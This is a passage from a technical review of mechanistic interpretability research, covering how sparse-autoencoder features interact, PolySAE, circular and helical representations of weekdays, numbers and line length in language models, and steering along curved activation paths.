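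HETA provides little information about interactions, even though Pramanik and colleagues present its curvature term as a way to capture them. It gives each token one score, and its curvature estimate uses only that token's own block of the Hessian. For M = x × y, that block is zero for both x and y. The masking term would measure the drop in output when either input is removed from (1, 1), but it wouldn't show that the drop depends on the other input. Pramanik and colleagues also argue that HETA's scores roughly add up to the total effect of the context, assuming that the blocks linking different tokens are negligible.

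### Composition and response

A method that only relates input words to the output cannot show where in the network an interaction arises. Let s be 1 if the text involves a star and 0 otherwise, and define c the same way for coffee. One toy network has the activation (s, c, sc), and its output is the third number. Another has the activation (s, c), and its later layers multiply the two numbers. Both networks output 1 if the text involves both a star and coffee, and 0 otherwise.

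In the network with three numbers, the interaction is in how the activation is composed. The activation for both concepts together is (1, 1, 1), while the activations for each concept alone, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), add up to only (1, 1, 0). The later layers are linear. In the network with two numbers, the activation for both concepts is exactly the sum of the separate activations, and the interaction is in how the later layers respond to it. A better description of the activations could capture the first interaction, but capturing the second requires experiments on the rest of the network.

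### Removing subsets of SAE features

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured interactions between features in the model's response. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one token. They subtracted the contributions of some of these features from the activation, left everything else in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error, and ran the remaining layers. Because the contributions add up in the activation, any interaction must come from the later layers.

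For each prompt, Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of the 65,536 subsets of sixteen features. They used 256 to fit a model of the output and tested it on the other 128. They did this in 18 settings, combining three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) with six behaviours: copying a name, subject-verb agreement, choosing a pronoun, completing a fact, comparing numbers, and identifying who gave something to whom.

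The simplest model gives each feature i a fixed effect θᵢ:

prediction(S) = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over all features i kept in the subset S

The additivity residual is the share of the output's variance that this model leaves unexplained. With g(S) for the measured output,

SAR₁ = average of (g(S) − prediction(S))² / variance of g(S)

A residual of 0.05 means that separate effects explain 95% of the variance. SAR₂ is the residual after adding a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs. If every feature has an even chance of being kept, and if the coefficients are the best possible ones,

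SAR₁ − SAR₂ = (sum over all pairs of Iᵢⱼ²) / (16 × variance of g(S))

Here Iᵢⱼ is the exact four-output interaction from above, averaged over all choices of the other 14 features. Two features that reinforce each other in some contexts and interfere in others can therefore have an average interaction near zero, in which case their effect counts as a higher-order interaction.

A small SAR₁ supports an additive approximation, but less strongly than it seems to, because SAR₁ can be well below 1 even when the output is a pure product of two features. If the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, its variance over the four subsets is 3/16. The best additive model predicts −¼ with neither feature, ¼ with one and ¾ with both, so it is off by ¼ every time. SAR₁ is then 1/16 divided by 3/16, or one third. The additive model therefore explains two thirds of the variance, and it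 never ranks a subset with output 0 above the one with output 1. Exclusive-or is the extreme case, with an SAR₁ of 1.

In the 18 settings, the median residual ranged from 0.015 for the giving task in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama. The separate effects also ranked new subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and measured outputs. Adding pairs improved the correlation in every setting and raised the average to 0.996. Adding 120 random triples instead worked less well in all 18 settings, so the improvement from pairs isn't just due to having more coefficients.

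A model can rank subsets well and still make other errors. For 5% to 13% of subsets, the additive model wrongly predicted whether the output would be higher or lower than with all 16 features. Including pairs reduced this to 2% to 11%. When the additive model was used to choose the subset with the highest output, the chosen subset's output was below the true maximum by an average of 2.7% of the available range, or 0.5% with pairs.

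These results come from layers 21 to 24, and the residuals were usually larger in earlier layers. At layers 8 and 9, SAR₁ was between 0.11 and 0.28 for copying, facts and the giving task. This would be expected if the later layers cause the interactions, since an early change passes through more of them. Llama's copying task was the exception, with a higher residual at layer 27 than at layer 8. Making the changes smaller, by subtracting only half of each contribution, lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, which agrees with Taylor's theorem. The residual also tends to grow with the number of features. For comparing numbers in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20, so the results for 16 features may not hold for circuits with hundreds.

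### Steering with several features at once

Ma and colleagues also tried adding features instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering vectors, each for a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and added them in 1,024 combinations. For each combination, they measured Llama's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They fitted the models to predict this accuracy using half of the combinations and tested them on the rest. The table gives the rank correlations, with the average from the removal experiments for comparison.

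| Experiment | Separate effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing features, average | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Steering, all questions | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Steering, chemistry | 0.317 | 0.713 |
| Steering, engineering | 0.873 | 0.869 |
| Steering, law | 0.506 | 0.416 |

Here the separate effects leave 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairwise interactions still leaves 39% unexplained. Combining the steering vectors that work best individually could easily give disappointing results, even if each was measured carefully.

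Adding pair terms made the ranking worse in four of the 14 subjects, including law. The best pairwise model can't be worse than the best additive one, because setting the pair coefficients to zero gives the additive model. The likely reason is overfitting, as the pairwise model has 137 coefficients and each subject has only 100 questions. Some of the 39% may also be fitting error.

It isn't clear why steering is so much less additive. A steering vector adds something that the activation may not have contained, and a vector added at layer 12 changes the inputs to the layers where the other vectors are added. Accuracy is also hard to predict because an answer changes only when one option's logit overtakes another's, so two vectors that are each too weak to change an answer may change it together. Ma and colleagues changed all of these factors at once, so their results don't separate these effects.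 Repeating the experiment with the same vectors but measuring the logit of the correct answer would show how much of the non-additivity comes from using accuracy as the measure.

### Are SAE directions better than random ones?

The low residuals in the removal experiments could mean that the later layers are nearly linear over such changes, in which case any directions would give low residuals. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that add up to the same total. With three features, one such mixture could be two thirds of the first contribution plus two thirds of the second minus one third of the third. They switched the mixtures on and off in the same way. The resulting activations have the same average and spread as before, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect.

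For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median residual was 0.022 with the SAE's own directions and 0.120 with the mixtures. The SAE's directions had the lower residual in all 18 settings, although the difference was tiny for comparing numbers in Mistral (0.065 against 0.066). The later layers and the 16-dimensional subspace are the same in both cases, so the choice of directions must cause the difference. This result favours SAEs, because it shows that the rest of the network processes their features more separately than it processes random mixtures.

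Random mixtures are a weak baseline, though. They can also contain a negative amount of a feature, which an ordinary SAE never produces, and the network may respond less predictably to such unusual activations. Comparing with directions from another method, such as principal component analysis, would be a harder test.

An SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't necessarily have more additive effects. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. For three behaviours, a prompt's additivity residual correlated with how often the additive model got the direction of an effect wrong, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. The correlations for reconstruction error were between −0.11 and −0.01.

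### PolySAE and the coffee star

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, deal with interactions in composition. An ordinary SAE reconstructs an activation by adding up a direction dᵢ for each feature, multiplied by the feature's strength zᵢ. PolySAE adds products of strengths:

reconstruction = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + a similar term for triples

Each pair has its own direction dᵢⱼ. To avoid learning 134 million of them separately, PolySAE builds them from a small set of shared directions, which adds about 3% to the number of parameters for GPT-2. It computes the strengths from the activation in the same way as an ordinary SAE.

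The main example is the word "Starbucks" in a text about espresso. PolySAE represents it with a feature for "star", a feature for "coffee" and the product of the two, which adds a direction for the brand. An ordinary SAE has such a direction only if it gives the brand its own feature, much as it may split a curved feature into several directions. Koromilas and colleagues argue that the product distinguishes the brand from a mere co-occurrence of star and coffee. This claim is too strong, because the product is present whenever both features are active at a token, whatever the reason.

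Koromilas and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on four language models, with three rules for limiting the number of active features. The table gives the results for TopK, which keeps only the 64 strongest features. The F1 scores measure how well one or five SAE features classify texts by properties such as topic, sentiment and language. The five-feature scores are the one-feature scores plus the average gains that Koromilas and colleagues report.

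| Model | Error, SAE / PolySAE | F1, one feature | F1, five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 / 0.55 | 67.1 / 77.9 | 82.3 / 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 0.04 | 71.2 / 77.0 | 81.4 / 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 75.9 / 81.9 | 86.1 / 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 / 1.65 | 67.7 / 68.4 | 84.6 / 77.6 |

PolySAE improved the one-feature score by about eight points on average across all 12 combinations of model and rule. The gain was smallest on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. With five features, the advantage shrank in most combinations and reversed on Gemma. PolySAE seems mainly to concentrate information in fewer features, which helps people who want to read them one at a time.

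The reconstruction results are less encouraging for the idea that activations contain products of features. PolySAE with λ₂ and λ₃ set to zero is an ordinary SAE, so it should reconstruct activations better than one if products are an important part of them. Its error was lower than the ordinary SAE's in three of the 12 combinations, equal in two and higher in seven. Substituting its reconstructions into the language model preserved the model's predictions about as well as substituting an ordinary SAE's. Perhaps 64 shared directions are too few, or the training didn't find the best solution.

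Koromilas and colleagues did find many pairs that make sense. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the pairs with a noticeable product term on how well each matched the combined meaning of its two features, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. The strength of a pair's product term had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features occur together, so the product terms don't simply reflect co-occurrence.

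They also steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts. With the features for "Canada" and "oil", for example, PolySAE led the model to name a controversial pipeline "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE led it to "Trans Mountain". PolySAE made the intended word more likely than the ordinary SAE did for 21 of the 27 concepts. The steering vector was dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of the two single-feature directions, so the experiment suggests that PolySAE learns better directions for single features but does not test the pair directions dᵢⱼ.

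## Curved arrangements observed in activations

The experiments on interactions treated a feature as present in a text to some degree, so one direction was enough to represent it. Days of the week, numbers and positions in a line have many values in a fixed order, and language models often arrange such values along circles, helices and other curves. Nearly all the curves found so far lie in subspaces of a few dimensions, where linear probes and patches still work if they use all of those dimensions together. The clearest exception comes from small recurrent networks.

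### Reading the day from a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly on a circle in some plane of its activation space.

| Day | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A linear probe can pick out any single day if its weights are that day's coordinates. With the weights (−0.22, 0.97), Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other days score lower, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Wednesday. Two linear readouts also give x and y, which determine the angle. Computing the angle from x and y is nonlinear but uses no other information from the activation.

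No single weighted sum of x and y puts the days in order from Monday to Sunday. The weights (1, 0) return x, which falls from Monday to Thursday and then rises, so Tuesday and Sunday get the same score. Other weights only move the turning points, and at most four consecutive days come out in order. A straight line can separate the weekend from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

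A feature can be multi-dimensional and still be linearly readable. The limits also apply only to this plane. If the activations for the seven days spread out over six dimensions, then for any order of the days, some weighted sum of the six coordinates puts them in that order.

### How strong the evidence for the weekday circle is

Two ordinary features can look like a circle when plotted together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore distinguish reducible features from irreducible ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. The weekday circle does not split in either way. On a unit circle, for example, y must be 0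 when x is 1, so the two coordinates aren't independent.

Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each candidate feature came to splitting into simpler ones. To find candidates, they grouped similar directions from SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the reconstructions for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century formed circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret, and they don't know whether the models have few such features or the method missed some.

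Engels and colleagues tested whether the circles causally affect models' answers to prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. GPT-2 also has circles, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it. The researchers moved the activation at the starting day's token to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, and the predicted day depended on the angle. Researchers dispute what positions between two days mean.

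This is good evidence that later layers take the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show how they calculate the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by going halfway round the circle.

A search for linear subspaces that could be patched suggests that the MLP of layer 18 combines the starting month with the number of months to add. At the last token of the prompt, patching the starting month worked more than 95% of the time just before this MLP, and the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points just after it. But no circle for the answer appeared reliably at that token until layers 22 to 25.

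Patching between tasks gives more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and such patches worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. In the other direction, a patch from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced "14" or "114". Patches in this direction gave the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. They still produced the correct sum for 63% of the month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, so some of those errors came from converting the sum into a month.

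Circles appear in layer 18, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers instead of every 12 months. Probes for these circles, trained only on addition, could be used to steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. Steering required enlarging the circles tenfold, which suggests that the circles alone don't determine the answers.

### Numbers on a helix

Circles with similar periods had already turned up in ordinary arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and described the activation for a number a between 0 and 99 as a weighted combination of

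a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term grows steadily, while each sine and cosine pair goes round a circle once every T numbers. With T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 fall on the same point, so a number's position on this circle gives its last digit. The first term turns the circles into a helix and lets a weighted sum put the numbers in order, as it could for the stars on the parabola in the first section.

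To test the description, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation of the first number in an addition problem with the matching point on the fitted helix. In GPT-J, patching in the real activation raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, a set of principal components by 6.13 and a polynomial curve by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so it is unlikely that the formula is just flexible enough to fit anything. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so it leaves out something these tasks require.

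Adding two numbers by rotating a circle isn't a linear operation. The formula

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

contains products of the two inputs, so the later layers have to respond to both numbers jointly. In GPT-J, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 do most of this work. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. A number can therefore be easy to read with linear probes even though the model's use of it is strongly nonlinear.

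Researchers have described language models' representations of numbers as lying on a straight line, on a logarithmic curve, or on separate circles for each digit. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that the straight-line and logarithmic descriptions are compatible, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges. In its measurements, the logarithm of a number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between activations, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%.

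### Counting the characters in a line

Much of the text on the internet has a fixed line width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to count the characters since the last line break, although it receives tokens rather than letters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages followed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² does not show that the count lies along a straight line. The researchers argue that a straight line would need either very long vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring ones. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without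 long vectors.

Removing the curve's subspace in an early layer hurt the model's predictions mainly when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model ended the line, and a change within the subspace's six dimensions was enough. The model evidently uses this subspace, but the replacements moved the activation from one point on the curve to another, so they don't test whether the shape between the points matters.

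The attention heads provide better evidence about the shape. The model represents the line width along a second curve, and certain heads rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so that the two match best when the line is nearly full. The cosine similarity between matching points is about 0.25 in the residual stream and almost 1 inside such a head. If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. Several heads use different offsets because a single head isn't precise enough; one gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left.

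The curve for the count also comes from several heads. Each of the important heads in layer 0 writes roughly along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs curves. Suppose that as the count goes from 0 to 50 to 100, one head writes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0), while another writes (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The sum goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is not a straight line. The heads in layer 1 receive this sum and curve it further. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

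The last step is close to linear. Late in the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary between words that fit on the line and words that do not predicts line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

### Codes that use size instead of direction

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes the code mentioned earlier, in which the size of a vector shows a symbol's position. The researchers trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time into a single vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols. Only the smallest networks relied on this code alone. Linear probes cannot decode it, and the researchers call it an "onion representation" because each position forms a layer at its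 own scale.

For example, suppose the symbol A adds 1 to the activation along some direction when it is in the first position, and 0.1 along the same direction when it is in the second. The total is 0.1 or 1.1 if A is in the second position, and 0 or 1 if it isn't. No threshold separates 0.1 and 1.1 from 0 and 1, so the network has to detect the large contribution and subtract it before it can read the small one.

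The table gives the percentage of successful interventions for networks with activations of different sizes.

| What the intervention changed | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A symbol's vector at the position's scale | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

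The causal evidence is strong for the small networks, where only the third method works. But that method adds the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled for the position, to the activation. In the terms of the first section, the encoding is a plain sum and the linear readout fails, so the onion resembles the crowded toy network more than the curved one. The larger networks also learned a separate subspace for each position.

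Large language models have far more capacity, so there is little reason to expect them to use onion representations, which encode position by magnitude. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that attention heads in a transformer wrote a token's position along a smooth two-dimensional curve, and that the magnitude of what they wrote was only weakly related to position. Even where magnitude does shrink with position, the onion model may be too simple. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) found that representations of the sounds in a word shrank with position, but their directions also rotated from one position to the next. Interventions that included this rotation worked much better from the fourth position onwards.

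### Whether any of these curves is a nonlinear representation

Geiger and colleagues stated in 2025 that no nonlinear causal variable was known in a pretrained large language model. The circles, the helix and the character count don't contradict this, because researchers could patch each of them through a linear subspace. One could object that the angle representing the weekday isn't a weighted sum of activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark agree with Engels and colleagues about the geometry and differ mainly over what to call it. Kantamneni and Tegmark count the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis, while Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that they fill a low-dimensional linear subspace.

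*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to being a later counterexample. In its experiments, a learned nonlinear change affected refusal more than linear ones did. But a flexible map can succeed for reasons other than how the model stores refusal, as the non-linear representation dilemma shows.

### Where the curves come from

The simplest explanation for the circles is that they reflect a pattern in the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) develops this explanation for word embeddings, simpler models that give each word one vector and learn only from how often words occur near each other. In these models, the dot product of two words' vectors roughly matches how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict.

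Suppose each season's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0 with those of neighbouring seasons and −1 with that of the opposite season. Dot products determine the shape of a set of points up to rotation and reflection, and these values place the four seasons at the corners of a square. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the twelve month vectors combine a circle that the months go round once a year with smaller circles that they go round two or more times. The two largest dimensions therefore show a plain circle, and the smaller ones add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve.

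The ripples also explain why linear probes can read positions along a curve so well. A weighted sum of waves with different wavelengths can approximate a straight line, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the probe uses more waves.

In word embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order after every co-occurrence of two months was removed from the statistics of English Wikipedia, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the time of year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words were not. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but large language models show closely matching shapes.

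*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the same reasoning to other symmetries. Chord statistics in Bach's chorales change little under transposition and inversion, and the predicted chord vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the learned ones. The similarity was much lower for objects in the night sky, at 0.55 in word embeddings from four astronomy books. In five of seven language models, however, the activations for these objects had the pattern the theory predicts for points on a sphere.

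*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) shows that the circle also depends on a shortage of dimensions. In a small autoencoder trained to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, the months formed a circle. When dimensions are scarce, related words contribute to each other's reconstruction, as "December" does for "Christmas". In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations form a cycle, the circle appeared when the autoencoder had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

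Circles can also appear without any correlations in the data if a task needs sines and cosines, as in networks trained on modular addition. Prieto and colleagues call features of this kind value-coding, because they represent a quantity and not just the presence of a word. The month circle in Llama-3.1-8B seems to come from text statistics, while the model's circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 look like value-coding features, since the model calculates with them. This would explain why the model doesn't use its month circle to add months.

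### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of a few directions, so it has no single component for a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the curve's subspace and is active at every point on the curve. In tiling, each direction covers one stretch of the curve. In dilution, many directions cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

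SAEs tend towards tiling because training rewards them for using few directions at a time. Engels and colleagues point out that an SAE needs two directions to reconstruct a day if those directions span the weekday plane, but only one if each day has its own direction.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on concepts such as weekdays, years, colours and temperature. They measured how well the best few directions could reconstruct each curve. Adding directions kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which indicates dilution. These concepts obviously vary along a scale, so the results don't show how common curves are among a model's features.

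A single SAE feature can therefore be easy to label and still misleading. When the input was a calendar year, most of the SAEs had some features that were active for one year in each decade and others that indicated the decade. "Years ending in 3" may be an accurate label for one of these features, but it doesn't show that the model arranges the years along a curve, and the feature can't identify a year without the others. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why steering with one feature is often unreliable, since it pushes the activation off the curve. Different training runs may also find different features because there are many ways to divide the same curve.

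A complete set of these local features can still describe a curve well. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two were active at a time, and together the ten closely reproduced the curve for all 150 counts.

It is hard to find the set of features that covers a curve without knowing the concept in advance. Engels and colleagues grouped features that point in similar directions, but features that cover different parts of a curve can point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other. This worked better than comparing directions, although the test covered only three features for each of three concepts. It also revealed a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement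 error in scientific texts.

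## Steering along straight and curved paths

Steering in a straight line between two values on a curve moves activations off the curve, so later layers receive activations unlike those that ordinary text produces. Two studies of steering around the weekday circle reached different conclusions. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) found that following the curve moves the model's answer smoothly from each day to the next. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found seven separate states with little that is meaningful between them. Both results can be right, because the two studies intervened at different places in the network.

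### The shortcut through the circle

On the evenly spaced circle from the previous section, Monday is at (1.00, 0.00) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), about 0.22 of the radius from the centre. In general, the midpoint between two days k steps apart is cos(k × 180°/7) times the radius from the centre, which gives 0.90 for neighbouring days and 0.62 for days two steps apart. Steering in a straight line therefore stays near the circle from Monday to Tuesday but passes close to the centre from Monday to Thursday.

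To stay on a curve, the steering vector has to change along the way. On the parabola of film reviews from the first section, the step from one star to two is (1, 3) and the step from two stars to three is (1, 5). *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers text-to-image models, uses the formula

a′ = a + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

where z is the activation's current position along the curve, γ(z) is the point on the curve at that position, and α is the steering strength. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zv, the formula reduces to a + αv, which is ordinary steering.

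### One curve for activations and one for answers

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with versions for months, letters and ages. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28, shortly before the model answers, and reduced it to its 64 main dimensions. They then averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

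A second curve describes the model's answers. Each answer is a list of probabilities, one for each day (or month, letter or age) and one for all other tokens combined. The researchers took the square root of each probability so that they could measure the difference between two answers as an ordinary distance, called the Hellinger distance. They again averaged by correct answer and drew a curve through the averages. The weekdays also form a circle here, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer.

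They then compared distances in the two spaces. On a circle of radius 1, the distances between days one, two and three steps apart are 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69 along the circle, but 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 in a straight line. The table shows how strongly each kind of distance between activations correlates with distance along the curve of answers. Its other rows give results of the steering experiments described below.

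| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Unnaturalness, curved steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Unnaturalness, straight steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse experiment, R² of the path found | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse experiment, R² of a straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

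Wurgaft and colleagues conclude from the correlations that the two curves have nearly the same geometry. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, especially for ages. Even if the ages from 10 to 100 sat at random points in both spaces, distances along curves drawn through them in order would correlate almost perfectly, because the distance from 20 to 50, for example, would be the sum of thirty steps in each space. The low straight-line correlations do show that the curves bend a great deal. In the most extreme case, a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, the curve of positions nearly closes on itself, and the straight-line correlation is 0.06.

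### What the model answers along each path

To steer from one day to another, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points on a path between the two days' averages and let the remaining layers run. Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, reports in its plain-language account, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, that the straight path from Monday to Friday also produces words that aren't days.

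The circle alone does not explain the jumps. The midpoint (0.05, 0.22) is close to the centre, but its direction from the centre is between Tuesday and Wednesday. Linear readouts for the days would therefore score those two highest, at 0.20 each, against 0.05 for Monday and Thursday. But the averages for the seven days can span six dimensions, and the circle has only two. If the days had perpendicular directions, the midpoint would be half Monday and half Thursday, with no Tuesday component. The jumps suggest that the layers after layer 28 use some of the extra dimensions.

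To measure how natural the answers are, Wurgaft and colleagues used the Bhattacharyya distance between two lists of probabilities p and q:

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is zero for identical lists and −log √½, or 0.35, between an answer split evenly over Monday and Thursday and one that gives Monday all the probability. Each steering path's total is the sum, over every point on the path, of the distance from the model's answer to the nearest point on the curve of answers. The totals were lower for curved steering than for straight steering on all four tasks, by a factor of 2.8 on average.

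Part of this advantage comes from the design. The fitted curve passes through the average activation for every answer in between, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday includes the real averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. We would therefore expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday". Between two averages, the curve of answers is interpolated, so a low score halfway from Monday to Tuesday means the answer resembles a blend of the two days, which the model may never give to a real question.

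Straight steering replaced the whole activation, whereas curved steering replaced only the 64 main dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. The factor of 2.8 therefore reflects both this difference and the difference in the shape of the path.

The reverse experiment is better evidence because it does not assume the activation curve. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points along the curve of answers and searched for activations that would make the model give those answers. The search started from a straight line and could change 32 dimensions. On every task, the path it found lay closer to the activation curve than the straight line did, though the match was only moderate for ages. To make the model say "Tuesday", the search had to move towards the place where activations for "Tuesday" normally lie. This is stronger evidence for the order of the points along the curve than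 for the stretches between them.

Wurgaft and colleagues also gave the model long random walks over a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, such as "film" and "rain", so that it had to infer from the prompt which words were neighbours. They fitted a curved surface to the model's activations. Moving along one axis of the surface changed the predicted word's row with little effect on its column, while steering along a straight line again made the prediction jump between the endpoints. The training text cannot have supplied this grid, so the usual explanation of the weekday circle, which relies on word statistics, does not apply here.

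### Learning the path without labels

Drawing the curve requires knowing the correct answer for every prompt and whether the answers form a circle or a line. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They trained a small encoder network to turn each activation into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the model's answers. Steering then follows the shortest path, as measured by the distance between codes. The method still needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven day names.

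They tested it on the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The unnaturalness scores use a different scale from those above, so they can only be compared within this table.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnaturalness, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Unnaturalness, labelled curve | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Unnaturalness, learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
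| Final probability of target, straight or labelled | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
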